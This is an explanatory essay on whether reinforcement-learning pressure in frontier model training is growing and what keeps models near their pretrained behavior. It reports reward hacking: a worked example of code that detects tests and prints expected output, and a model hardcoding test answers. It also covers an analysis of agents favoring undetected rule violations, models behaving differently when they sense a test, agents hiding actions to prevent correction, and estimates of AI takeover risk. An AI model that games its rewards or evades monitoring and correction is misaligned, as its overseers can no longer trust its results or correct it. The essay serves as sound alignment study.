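# Is optimization pressure growing in frontier AI training and deployment?

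## How training pushes a model and what holds it near its starting point

Optimization pressure is how strongly training, or search during use, favors the highest-scoring behavior over what an AI model would otherwise do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, are first trained to predict text that people wrote, and much of their ordinary, human-like behavior comes from that training. Later training rewards them for results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests. This makes models more capable, but it can also teach them to earn high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers and researchers disagree about whether the pressure is growing and whether the things that have kept models close to their starting behavior still work.

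### The stages of training

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training covers everything developers do to the model afterwards. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) names three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

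Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction task but trains the model on worked examples, such as questions with good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes attempts without examples to imitate. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. In RL, the model is called a policy, which means that it assigns a probability to each thing it might do next in any situation. A complete attempt at a task, with all its reasoning and actions, is a rollout, and the score is the reward. The reward may come from a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. It may also come from an automatic check, such as a test suite or a known answer, in which case it is called a verifiable reward.

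In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). An update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. If two of eight attempts pass a test, those two become more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

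The order of the training stages has changed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the early standard, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. OpenAI fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 examples, trained a reward model, and then ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, put RL on verifiable problems at the center of training. Its developers fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, ran RL until scores leveled off, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with more RL on mixed rewards. In several 2026 recipes, developers start with a shared round of fine-tuning, then train specialist copies of the model, each with extensive RL in its own field. The recipes that give a number use nine or more specialists. Developers then train a single student model to match the specialists' probabilities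 on the student's own attempts.

A current model may therefore go through RL more than once, with each round starting from the model that earlier rounds produced. Staying close to that starting point does not necessarily keep the model close to the base model.

### The reference penalty and its exact solution

RL on its own raises the probability of whatever scores well, however strange. Developers of preference-trained models answered this with a cost. They kept a frozen copy of the model, the reference model, and charged the policy for differing from it. In the notation of *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), lightly simplified, training maximizes

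expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the policy in training and p₀ the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the responses y that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the policy often gives responses that the reference model found unlikely. The number β sets the price of that movement. The reference, the paper adds, is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which RL starts.

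Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only on responses like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy producing such responses. The penalty also steadies the optimization, because a change to the policy is worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty.

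For a fixed prompt the objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives in a few lines. Add a multiplier that keeps the probabilities summing to one, set the derivative for each response to zero, and log(p(y)/p₀(y)) comes out as r(y)/β plus a constant, where r(y) is the reward. Hence

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. For any β above zero this solution is the only one, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes, because the objective is strictly concave. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) follows it through the control theory of the 2000s to language-model researchers, who largely rediscovered it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on post-training, calls the result the "reward-tilted reference", which is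 a fair picture: the old distribution, leaning toward reward.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another shows that the odds between them change by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β). Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β, so comparing β values from different training recipes means little unless their rewards are on the same scale.

Take a programming task with three possible responses. The reference model gives an ordinary solution with probability 0.899, a better solution with probability 0.100, and an exploit, say code that recognizes the test and prints the expected output, with probability 0.001. The scoring is flawed. It awards 0.5 to the ordinary solution, 0.6 to the better one and 1.0 to the exploit. The formula then gives:

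| | Ordinary solution | Better solution | Exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.51 |
| β = 1 | 88.9% | 10.9% | 0.2% | 0.51 |
| β = 0.1 | 68% | 21% | 11% | 0.58 |
| β = 0.05 | 4% | 3% | 93% | 0.97 |

At β = 1, almost nothing changes. At β = 0.1, the better solution's share has doubled, but the exploit's share has grown more than a hundredfold. At β = 0.05, the exploit dominates and the better solution falls below its starting share. Average reward never falls as β decreases, so a developer who watched only that number would think training was going well.

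The jump between the last two rows occurs because the penalty for moving all the probability onto the exploit falls below the gain in average reward. The gain is about 0.49, and the penalty is β × log(1000), or about 6.9β, which is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.35 at β = 0.05.

The result depends on the exploit's starting probability as well as on the penalty β. If the reference model had given the exploit a one-in-a-million probability, training with β = 0.05 would have raised it to only 1.3%. With no exploit available, the same low β would have raised the better solution's probability to 45%. The weak penalty does harm here only because one response, the exploit, has the wrong score.

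The formula describes where training is heading, but a real run may stop well short of that. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so practical algorithms approximate the solution by sampling. The formula also assumes that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. Zhao observes that language models nearly always do, though the probability of a long sequence of tokens can be extremely small.

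### What else keeps training local

Training is local when behavior that was very unlikely under the starting model remains unlikely. The penalty is only one of the things that help keep training local, and some of the others would remain if developers removed it.

The oldest influence holding a model near its starting point is that it starts out pretrained. Lambert points out that classical RL begins with a policy that acts at random and has to discover everything by trial and error. A language model is already very competent when RL begins, so most of its early attempts look sensible, and training reinforces decent behavior before anything odd appears.

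RL also learns from the model's own samples, so it can't reward an exploit the model never tries. In the three-option example, a thousand rollouts have a 63% chance of containing the exploit. If the exploit had a one-in-a-million chance per rollout, that probability would fall to about 0.1%. This protection is imperfect because neural networks generalize, so rewarding a shortcut on one problem may make a related shortcut more likely on another.

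*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves a stronger result for an idealized case in which the reward is 0 or 1. Discarding a model's failed attempts and keeping the successes in their original proportions produces the always-successful distribution closest in KL to that model. Policy gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, repeats steps of this kind. The paper shows that, under suitable regularity conditions and for a convex family of policies, such training converges to the always-successful policy nearest to the starting model, even when the objective has no penalty for moving away from it. Supervised fine-tuning has no such tendency, because its examples come from outside the model and can pull it to any distribution.

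To test which feature of RL was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions using four methods. The methods differed in whether they used the model's own samples or fixed data, and in whether they learned from wrong answers as well as right ones. The two that used the model's own samples reached the same accuracy as the others with a much smaller shift in KL. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that RL erases less of a model's existing knowledge than supervised fine-tuning does. However, its analysis of simple bell-shaped distributions shows that the ranking can reverse when the initial policy has a single peak. The paper suggests that language models more closely resemble the case with several peaks.

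Training ends at the policy nearest the starting point among those that always succeed, but the theorem doesn't limit how far away that policy can be. Suppose the test in the example becomes pass or fail, and both the better solution and the exploit pass. Training then ends with 99% better solutions and 1% exploits, because the two keep their original ratio of a hundred to one. If only the exploit passes, the nearest policy that always succeeds is the one that always uses the exploit.

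Learning rate and stopping time are cruder controls. A small learning rate shrinks every update, and ending the run early leaves the policy partway to where training would have taken it. Some implementations also stop early within a single batch of data. Bista's sample code, for example, stops training on a batch once the estimated KL between the model that produced the batch and the current one passes 0.03.

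### Clipping limits the step, the penalty limits the distance

Clipping is a separate mechanism from the reference penalty, though people easily mistake it for a substitute. It comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 algorithm from which GRPO descends. PPO divides the probability that the current policy gives to an action by the probability that the action had when the model produced it. If the action turned out well, training raises this ratio, but only up to 1 + ε, where ε is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Beyond that point, the gradient for that action is zero, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out case by case. If the action turned out badly, training lowers the ratio, but only down to 1 − ε.

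The denominator of that ratio comes from the model that generated the latest batch, so it changes with each batch. Suppose ε is 0.2, every batch contains the exploit, and every update raises the exploit's probability by the full 20%. After 35 updates, that probability has risen from 0.001 to above one half, though no single update has exceeded the limit. The reference penalty instead compares the model with a frozen copy, so by the 35th update it would reflect a nearly 600-fold increase.

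Some training objectives contain both a clipped ratio and a KL penalty. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), the ratio compares the current policy with the one that produced the rollouts, and the penalty compares it with the pretrained model. Lambert makes the same distinction and reports that many recent recipes control drift from the policy that produced the rollouts but have dropped the penalty on drift from the initial model.

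*The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives this some mathematical support. It shows that in training with β = 0, the estimated KL between one policy and the next has an upper bound if the ratios stay within the clipping range. The bound covers only one update and is proportional to the length of the response. With ε = 0.2, it is about 0.22 per token, or 220 for a response of a thousand tokens, which rules out very little. For small steps, the paper obtains a tighter bound, of order ε².

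*Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (2026) proves that no fixed bound on accumulated drift exists for the updates in which clipping is inactive. Noise in the advantage estimates alone moves the policy a little each time. The expected movement per update has a floor proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the total grows at least in proportion to the number of updates. This does not show that PPO drifts without limit in practice, a caveat the paper includes. The result also concerns the length of the path, and a policy that wanders can end up near where it began. Inactive clipping is not rare. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of RL with unreliable checks, notes that the ratio clipping limits approaches 1 as the learning rate shrinks. It finds that at small enough rates clipping has no influence on the main course of training, whereas a KL penalty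 acts directly on the total probability of bad answers.

Even within one update, clipping applies only to actions that the model sampled, as *Entropy Ratio Clipping as a Soft Global Constraint for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so the probabilities of all other actions can drift. Bista adds that clipping removes the incentive to go further but sets no hard bound on KL, which is why careful implementations monitor KL separately.

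The reference penalty also permits large moves away from the reference model when the gain in reward outweighs it. But it does limit how far the optimal policy can be from the reference. That policy must score at least as well on the penalized objective as the reference model, which incurs no penalty, so its KL divergence from the reference cannot exceed its gain in expected reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. At β = 0 this limit disappears, and only the other restraints can keep the policy close to the reference.

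### Two meanings of "optimizer"

Much of the worry about strong optimization concerns a global maximizer, a system that searches every possible option and takes the one with the highest score. A comment on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes such an agent as a short computer program that lists all plans, applies a grader to each, and returns the top scorer. Those plans include every one that would fool the grader. The commenter objects that the program evaluates what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but not what would happen if it generated plans by a given method.

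A local improver starts from what it already does and shifts toward the parts that score better. Its results depend on where it began. In the three-option example, a global maximizer picks the exploit whether the reference model gave it one chance in a thousand or one in a trillion, because that number never enters its calculation. For a local improver that number can decide the matter. (The essay *Two senses of “optimizer”* uses the word for a different contrast, between a program that solves a computational problem and a system that steers its surroundings. Either of those could be global or local.)

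The penalized objective contains both types. When β is large, the solution stays very close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, the solution puts all its weight on the highest-scoring response that has any probability under the reference model. Language models give nearly every response some probability, so this comes close to global maximization. Search during use, such as sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, also pushes toward global maximization. Actual training falls somewhere between the two extremes, and the algebra alone doesn't determine where.

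Four trends could increase optimization pressure. First, more RL means more updates, each with its own clipping allowance, and more rollouts in which a rare exploit can turn up. Second, longer tasks can involve hundreds of actions, which gives the model more points at which an unusual action might raise the reward, and the result is often checked only at the end. Third, lowering the coefficient β weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and setting it to zero removes the penalty. Fourth, greater autonomy in deployment gives an agent more actions to choose from and leaves fewer people watching each one.

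## The view that the restraints are weakening

Some researchers treat these four trends as parts of one process, in which RL wears away the human habits that models learned in pretraining. The argument has six steps:

1. A model's human-like behavior comes from pretraining on text that people wrote.
2. RL rewards outcomes, whether or not a person would have reached them in the same way.
3. RL makes up a growing part of training.
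4. Fewer terms in the training objective tie the model to its starting point.
5. Longer tasks leave more room for unintended routes to a high score.
6. Rare, high-scoring behavior therefore becomes more common, including behavior that nobody wanted.

The safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes each argue for some of these steps. So do the RL advocates David Silver and Richard Sutton, who are far more hopeful about where RL leads.

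### High scores and real help

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report, paraphrases the two men's argument that RLHF gives a model an incentive to score highly on a task, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading. Hinton made a similar point in his own words, saying that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended."

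This gap between score and purpose has existed since RLHF began, so it can't show on its own that the problem is getting worse. The argument that it is getting worse depends on the claims about more RL, weaker ties and longer tasks.

Christiano told the audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." In *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he says a takeover means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and that nobody, including a president, could stop them. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will slow it down. In a podcast interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also said there was about a one-in-three chance that developers will build superintelligence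 within a year if there is no slowdown.

These figures do not measure how fast the restraints on training are weakening. In the interview, Christiano's reasons for his estimate include very rapid gains in capability, poor security at AI companies, and risk assessment too immature to detect when things go wrong. A reader could accept either his estimate or the claim that RL is eroding human-like behavior while doubting the other.

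Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said in an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ryan Greenblatt*, that after several years of RL "the idea of appeasing the grader is way, way, way more salient" to AI models than it used to be. He said a flawed reward can teach a model either a particular trick, such as the habit Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had of writing expected test answers directly into its code, or a general tendency to seek whatever a grader would score highly. He thinks models have moved somewhat from particular tricks toward the general tendency, though he expects most individual cases to resemble something in training.

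The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had previously taken comfort from the idea that RL strengthens only the acts it rewards, so a scheme that never came up in training would stay rare. If a model instead learns to seek high scores in general, it could find such a scheme the first time one became available. The fact that RL cannot reward an exploit the model never tries would then offer less protection.

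Safety rules may not help if agents earn more reward by breaking them. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes agents that earn reward for completing a task and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time when it obeys the rule and 90% of the time when it breaks it. It earns one point for success and loses one point if caught. Breaking the rule earns more on average whenever the monitor catches fewer than 40% of violations. At a 30% catch rate, a violation earns an average of 0.6 points, compared with 0.5 for obedience.

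Raising the penalty to four points lowers that threshold to 10%. But training can also make the agent better at evading the monitor, so the catch rate may fall as training continues. Baum concludes that under such conditions an agent can come to treat safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what people want. More training could then make the agent less safe. This analysis of incentives shows when violations would benefit the agent, but not how often real training meets those conditions.

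### Leaving human data behind

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the most ambitious case for RL in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL. They argue that models should move beyond imitation because high-quality human data is running out and imitating people cannot produce discoveries people have not made. They expect learning from experience to become the main source of improvement and to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems."

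Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. They want to extend this approach beyond mathematics. Agents would learn over months or years, act through software as well as conversation, and receive rewards based on measured results such as exam scores or the strength of a new material. They argue that human raters limit performance because an agent cannot discover a strategy better than its raters can appreciate.

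Silver and Sutton's essay treats several steps of the worried argument as goals. It calls for exploration methods that find behaviors "radically different from human priors" and suggests that more efficient forms of thought than human language surely exist. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret. They do not discuss whether a penalty should keep an agent close to a pretrained model.

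The essay is good evidence of intent, and Silver has acted on it. He left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around one billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post about the venture. The essay cannot show how far the developers of today's leading models have followed the same course.

Silver and Sutton propose to keep such agents on track by letting users adjust the reward. For a person who asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the formula would then be adjusted based on how satisfied the person is. People could correct a wrong reward by trial and error.

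Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful future AI will consist of RL agents but rejects this plan for controlling them. He points out that an agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Developers can usually fix such a problem by changing the reward and training again, which Byrnes calls the "usual agent debugging loop." He expects this to work for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing.

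Byrnes also explains why imitation and RL should produce different characters. In pretraining, a model that sees a person write a word in some context becomes more likely to write that word in that context, so it picks up human manners along with human knowledge. An RL agent that watches people learns facts about them, including what they want, but those facts alone give it no reason to act as they do. It will be considerate only if being considerate has led to reward, or if the reward function values consideration for its own sake. Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function. In another essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he expects failures of this kind to "come roaring back" because developers write RL reward functions in code rather than natural language.

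Byrnes's argument applies only partly to current models. In April 2025 he thought that language models' abilities came overwhelmingly from pretraining. He described RL's contribution, and the bad behavior that came with it, as small but increasing. His most alarming predictions concern agents in which RL has largely displaced imitation, so how much they apply to today's models depends on how far those models have moved in that direction.

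### Which steps are facts and which is an inference

The first five steps are empirical claims, and someone with access to the right training records or experiments could check each of them. The sixth is an inference from the others. Each could turn out to be wrong:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Human-like behavior comes from pretraining | Models pretrained on little human text behave just as humanly after later training |
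| RL rewards outcomes, whatever the route | Leading recipes base much of the reward on how the model behaved along the way |
| RL is a growing part of training | RL's share of computation or cost stays flat or falls |
| Fewer terms tie the model to its start | New recipes keep the reference penalty or add an equally strong restraint |
| Longer tasks leave more room for unintended routes | The same model takes such routes no more often on long tasks than on short ones |
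| Unwanted high-scoring behavior becomes more common | It stays flat or falls as RL grows, on tests the model cannot tell from real use |

How well the claim about outcomes holds depends partly on the reward. It fits a test suite better than it fits preference training, where human raters can mark down a correct answer for being rude or dishonest.

Growth in RL spending would also be weaker evidence than it looks. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL often gives one score for a whole rollout. The same amount of computation may therefore change a model less in RL than in pretraining.

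Simple arithmetic supports the claim about longer tasks. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying something unintended at each action, it will do so at least once in about 1% of ten-action tasks and 39% of 500-action tasks. This calculation assumes the chance is the same at every action, and it does not account for whether the unintended act raises the score. If the act lowers the score, training will discourage it.

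A weak version of the final inference is almost true by definition, since RL is designed to make high-scoring behavior more common. That behavior may be what developers hoped for, such as a proof no mathematician had thought of. Silver and Sutton want more behavior of this kind. The worrying version also assumes that graders often score an unwanted route above the intended one, that models find such routes during training, and that developers fail to train the resulting habits away. In the programming example, a low β was harmful only because the scoring favored the exploit.

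Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI developed a test of whether RL makes a model follow its grader's preferences. They took copies of a model from different points in its RL training and used invented documents to teach each copy the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then tracked whose preferences the model followed as RL went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the shift toward the grader's preferences that the original test had found. This is evidence against the idea that all such training produces reward seekers, but a course project on one open model cannot rule out the effect in models trained with more RL or on different tasks.

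### The objection that current models mostly behave well

Patel argued to Greenblatt that if RL were eroding good behavior, one might expect to see it by now. He cited Anthropic's alignment audits, which give models opportunities to misbehave, such as copying their own weights or cheating on a coding task. He noted that models had become less willing to misbehave, though not at every step, while RL grew from a negligible part of training to what he guessed was nearly half of the computation.

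Greenblatt agreed that better scores are some evidence of better behavior and said that worse scores would concern him more. But he suspects that models recognize most of these audits as tests. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano made the same point in Toronto: "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested." Christiano said that models already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants. According to Baum, training could produce this because an agent that can distinguish alignment training from ordinary tasks may learn to respect safety rules only during alignment training.

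Patel asked how anyone could falsify a theory in which improving results may hide a worsening problem. The objection is a strong one, because if a good result is always taken to mean that the model noticed the test, no test can count in the model's favor. That explanation can be tested only if researchers can measure whether a model recognizes a test, or observe the model in ordinary use.

In his other reply, Greenblatt said that since early 2025 he had expected bad behavior to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious. Developers find cheating and train against it, which removes only the kinds they can detect. He thinks this is roughly what has happened, except for a recent rise in bad behavior that he had not expected.

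However, worse incidents would not by themselves prove him right. If models misbehave a tenth as often per task but people give them a hundred times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises tenfold, and the most serious one will probably be worse than before. More capable models can also do more damage with the same inclinations. A fairer test would give older and newer models the same tasks and the same powers, then compare their behavior.

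Byrnes needs neither reply, because he takes the good behavior of current models largely at face value. He regards it as some evidence that they are not secretly callous, since they learned this behavior from people. He denies only that it is much evidence about future agents that learn mainly from reward.

Patel also argued that developers apply enormous pressure in the other direction. They train models on examples of good conduct, reward it in thousands of invented situations and test for failures in ways no parent could test a child. Greenblatt accepted that developers have these extra tools but said it was unclear how the opposing pressures would balance. He could imagine AI systems being well aligned by the time they fully automate AI research, but he did not think developers were clearly on track for that.

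## The view that models stay close to what pretraining made them

The argument that the restraints are weakening assumes that RL can move a model away from human-like behavior. Some researchers doubt that it can move a model far. They hold that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's abilities and ways of behaving, and that later training mostly selects among these.

### A character learned in pretraining

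The best-known version of this view is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic. It argues that predicting text requires a model to represent what characters want and believe, for example when it continues a story about two colleagues who want the same job. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns to simulate a wide range of such characters, or personas, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes when it responds to a user.

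The essay's formal statement describes post-training as updating on evidence. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over characters the Assistant might be, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each training example shows the Assistant responding to an input in a certain way, which shifts probability toward the characters likely to respond that way. A model can still learn new skills in post-training, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, but on this account it learns them as things the Assistant knows how to do.

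This view explains some otherwise bizarre results. Researchers who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code found that it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model did not develop this broader malice, because writing the code was then just following instructions.

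Studies of models' internal activity also support this view. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions in this activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) finds that fine-tuning models on third-person stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories contain no direct evidence about the Assistant.

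Marks and colleagues also report a result that doesn't fit the simplest version of their account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's text, so the Assistant was not speaking. It made the coin land on the probability problem's side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model typically split about evenly. Post-training had therefore changed more than which character speaks the Assistant's lines.

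Much of the evidence for persona selection comes from supervised fine-tuning. In RL, a high-scoring response may be one that no familiar character would give, so the claim that RL also mostly selects among existing personas needs a separate argument.

### At most one bit per rollout

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares how many bits of information a model can receive from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (RL). One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

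Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000, so specifying one takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from a single token of pretraining. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Ord puts it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

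A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per rollout, and it reaches that maximum only when the model passes half the time. At a 99% pass rate, the average is 0.08 bits because a pass is so predictable. Over a rollout of 100,000 tokens, one bit comes to 0.00001 bits per token, 300,000 times less than the 3 bits per token from pretraining, and this gap widens as tasks get longer.

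The totals are just as lopsided. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which at one bit each would fit in less than a megabyte. Ord estimates that GPT-4 trained on about ten trillion tokens. At 3 bits each, that is more than five million times as much information.

If a model learns so little from RL, a very small change to the model should be enough to store what it learns. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. In RL on mathematics problems, even the smallest standard add-on performed as well as training the whole network. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, occupying 26 bytes, in a model with about 7.6 billion parameters. The model's average score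 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% after full RL training.

A 26-byte update is too small to store much new mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, perhaps toward longer answers. They tested only mathematics, and the Qwen models they used responded to tiny updates far better than Meta's Llama models did, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that RL can get most of its gains by drawing out abilities the model already has.

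Ord is careful about how far his argument goes. His figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less than the ceiling from either kind of training. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is always relevant to the task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely matters. He concludes that RL can produce great depth in the tasks developers train on but will add little breadth elsewhere. (In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he argues separately that returns to RL spending are poor.)

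The difference in value may explain why RL works at all. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog essay, points out that RL can bring large gains in as few as ten updates, which pretraining could never do. It argues that nearly all the information in pretraining concerns things other than the task, while every bit of reward concerns success, so RL can make a small but very precise change to an already strong model. The essay sets aside the possibility that the reward is wrong. With a flawed reward, RL would move the model just as precisely toward exploiting the flaw.

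### Ten bits can be enough

Ord argues that there is a limit to how much RL can teach a model from scratch. This does not imply that RL leaves the model's behavior roughly where it was.

In the earlier penalty calculation, the reference model gave the exploit a probability of 0.001. Picking one option out of a thousand takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, which is the same quantity as the log(1000) ≈ 6.9 in that calculation, in different units. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would in principle be enough for half a million selections of that size.

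Suppose only the exploit earns reward, and each success doubles the exploit's probability. The first success takes about 1,000 rollouts on average, the next about 500, the next 250, and so on. After ten doublings, or about 2,000 rollouts, the exploit is close to certain. The model has received only a tiny amount of information per token, but it has gone from almost never using the exploit to almost always using it.

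What stops RL from selecting much rarer behavior is the search:

| Starting probability | Bits needed to select it | Average rollouts to find it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 | 1 trillion |

Lowering a behavior's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the bits, but it multiplies the expected number of tries needed to find the behavior by a million. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's could be expected to find behavior in the third row if every rollout offers a chance to try it, but not behavior in the last row unless something makes it more likely during the run.

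Persona selection also allows a small amount of training to select a very different character. Suppose pretraining gives a malicious Assistant odds of 1 to 999, and a malicious character is twice as likely as a benign one to produce each training example. After ten such examples the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about a thousand to one in favor of malice. These numbers are only illustrative, because real training examples are not independent evidence.

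A model's behavior can change greatly with very little guidance. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model OLMo-2 on arithmetic word problems and gave out rewards at random. In one set of 16 runs, accuracy rose by an average of only 4.5 percentage points, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. The rewards contained no information about which answers were correct, and identifying the best of 16 runs takes only four bits, so the ability must have come almost entirely from the model.

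"Close to pretraining" can mean that a trained model does only what its base model might conceivably have done, or that it does what its base model usually did. The evidence for selection supports the first claim, but locality, in the sense that unlikely behavior stays unlikely, requires the second.

### When rewards say more, and when the stock is bad

The one-bit ceiling applies to pass-or-fail rewards. A grader that checks ten separate requirements can provide up to ten bits per rollout. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

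Detailed grading can also lead a model step by step to behavior that was extremely unlikely at the start of training, and this effect matters more for locality. Suppose a behavior requires five unusual choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. The model would make all five together about once in 10¹⁵ rollouts, so training would never reinforce the behavior if the grader rewarded only the complete version. If the grader gives partial credit for each choice, training can make the choices common one at a time, in perhaps ten thousand rollouts.

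Developers can also transfer what models learn through RL by using a denser training signal. A student model trained to match specialists' probabilities receives information at every token. Bridgewater (2026), for example, describes training an unrestricted teacher with RL and then distilling it into a student whose changes fit in a few kilobytes. The student avoids the one-bit limit, but it is still copying behavior that its teachers had to find through RL.

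Another reply is that even if RL only selects from what a model learned in pretraining, that material includes plenty of bad behavior. Pretraining text is full of liars, cheats and people who will do anything for power, as well as stories about AI systems that turn on their makers. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded this. They also cite work in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse.

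Marks and colleagues still find this view somewhat reassuring. If dangerous behavior comes from ambition, paranoia or resentment, people will recognize it, and researchers can use the many human examples in the pretraining data to look for its traces inside the model. Developers can also add stories about admirable AI systems to that data. In the same work on pretraining data, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI made the finished assistant behave better.

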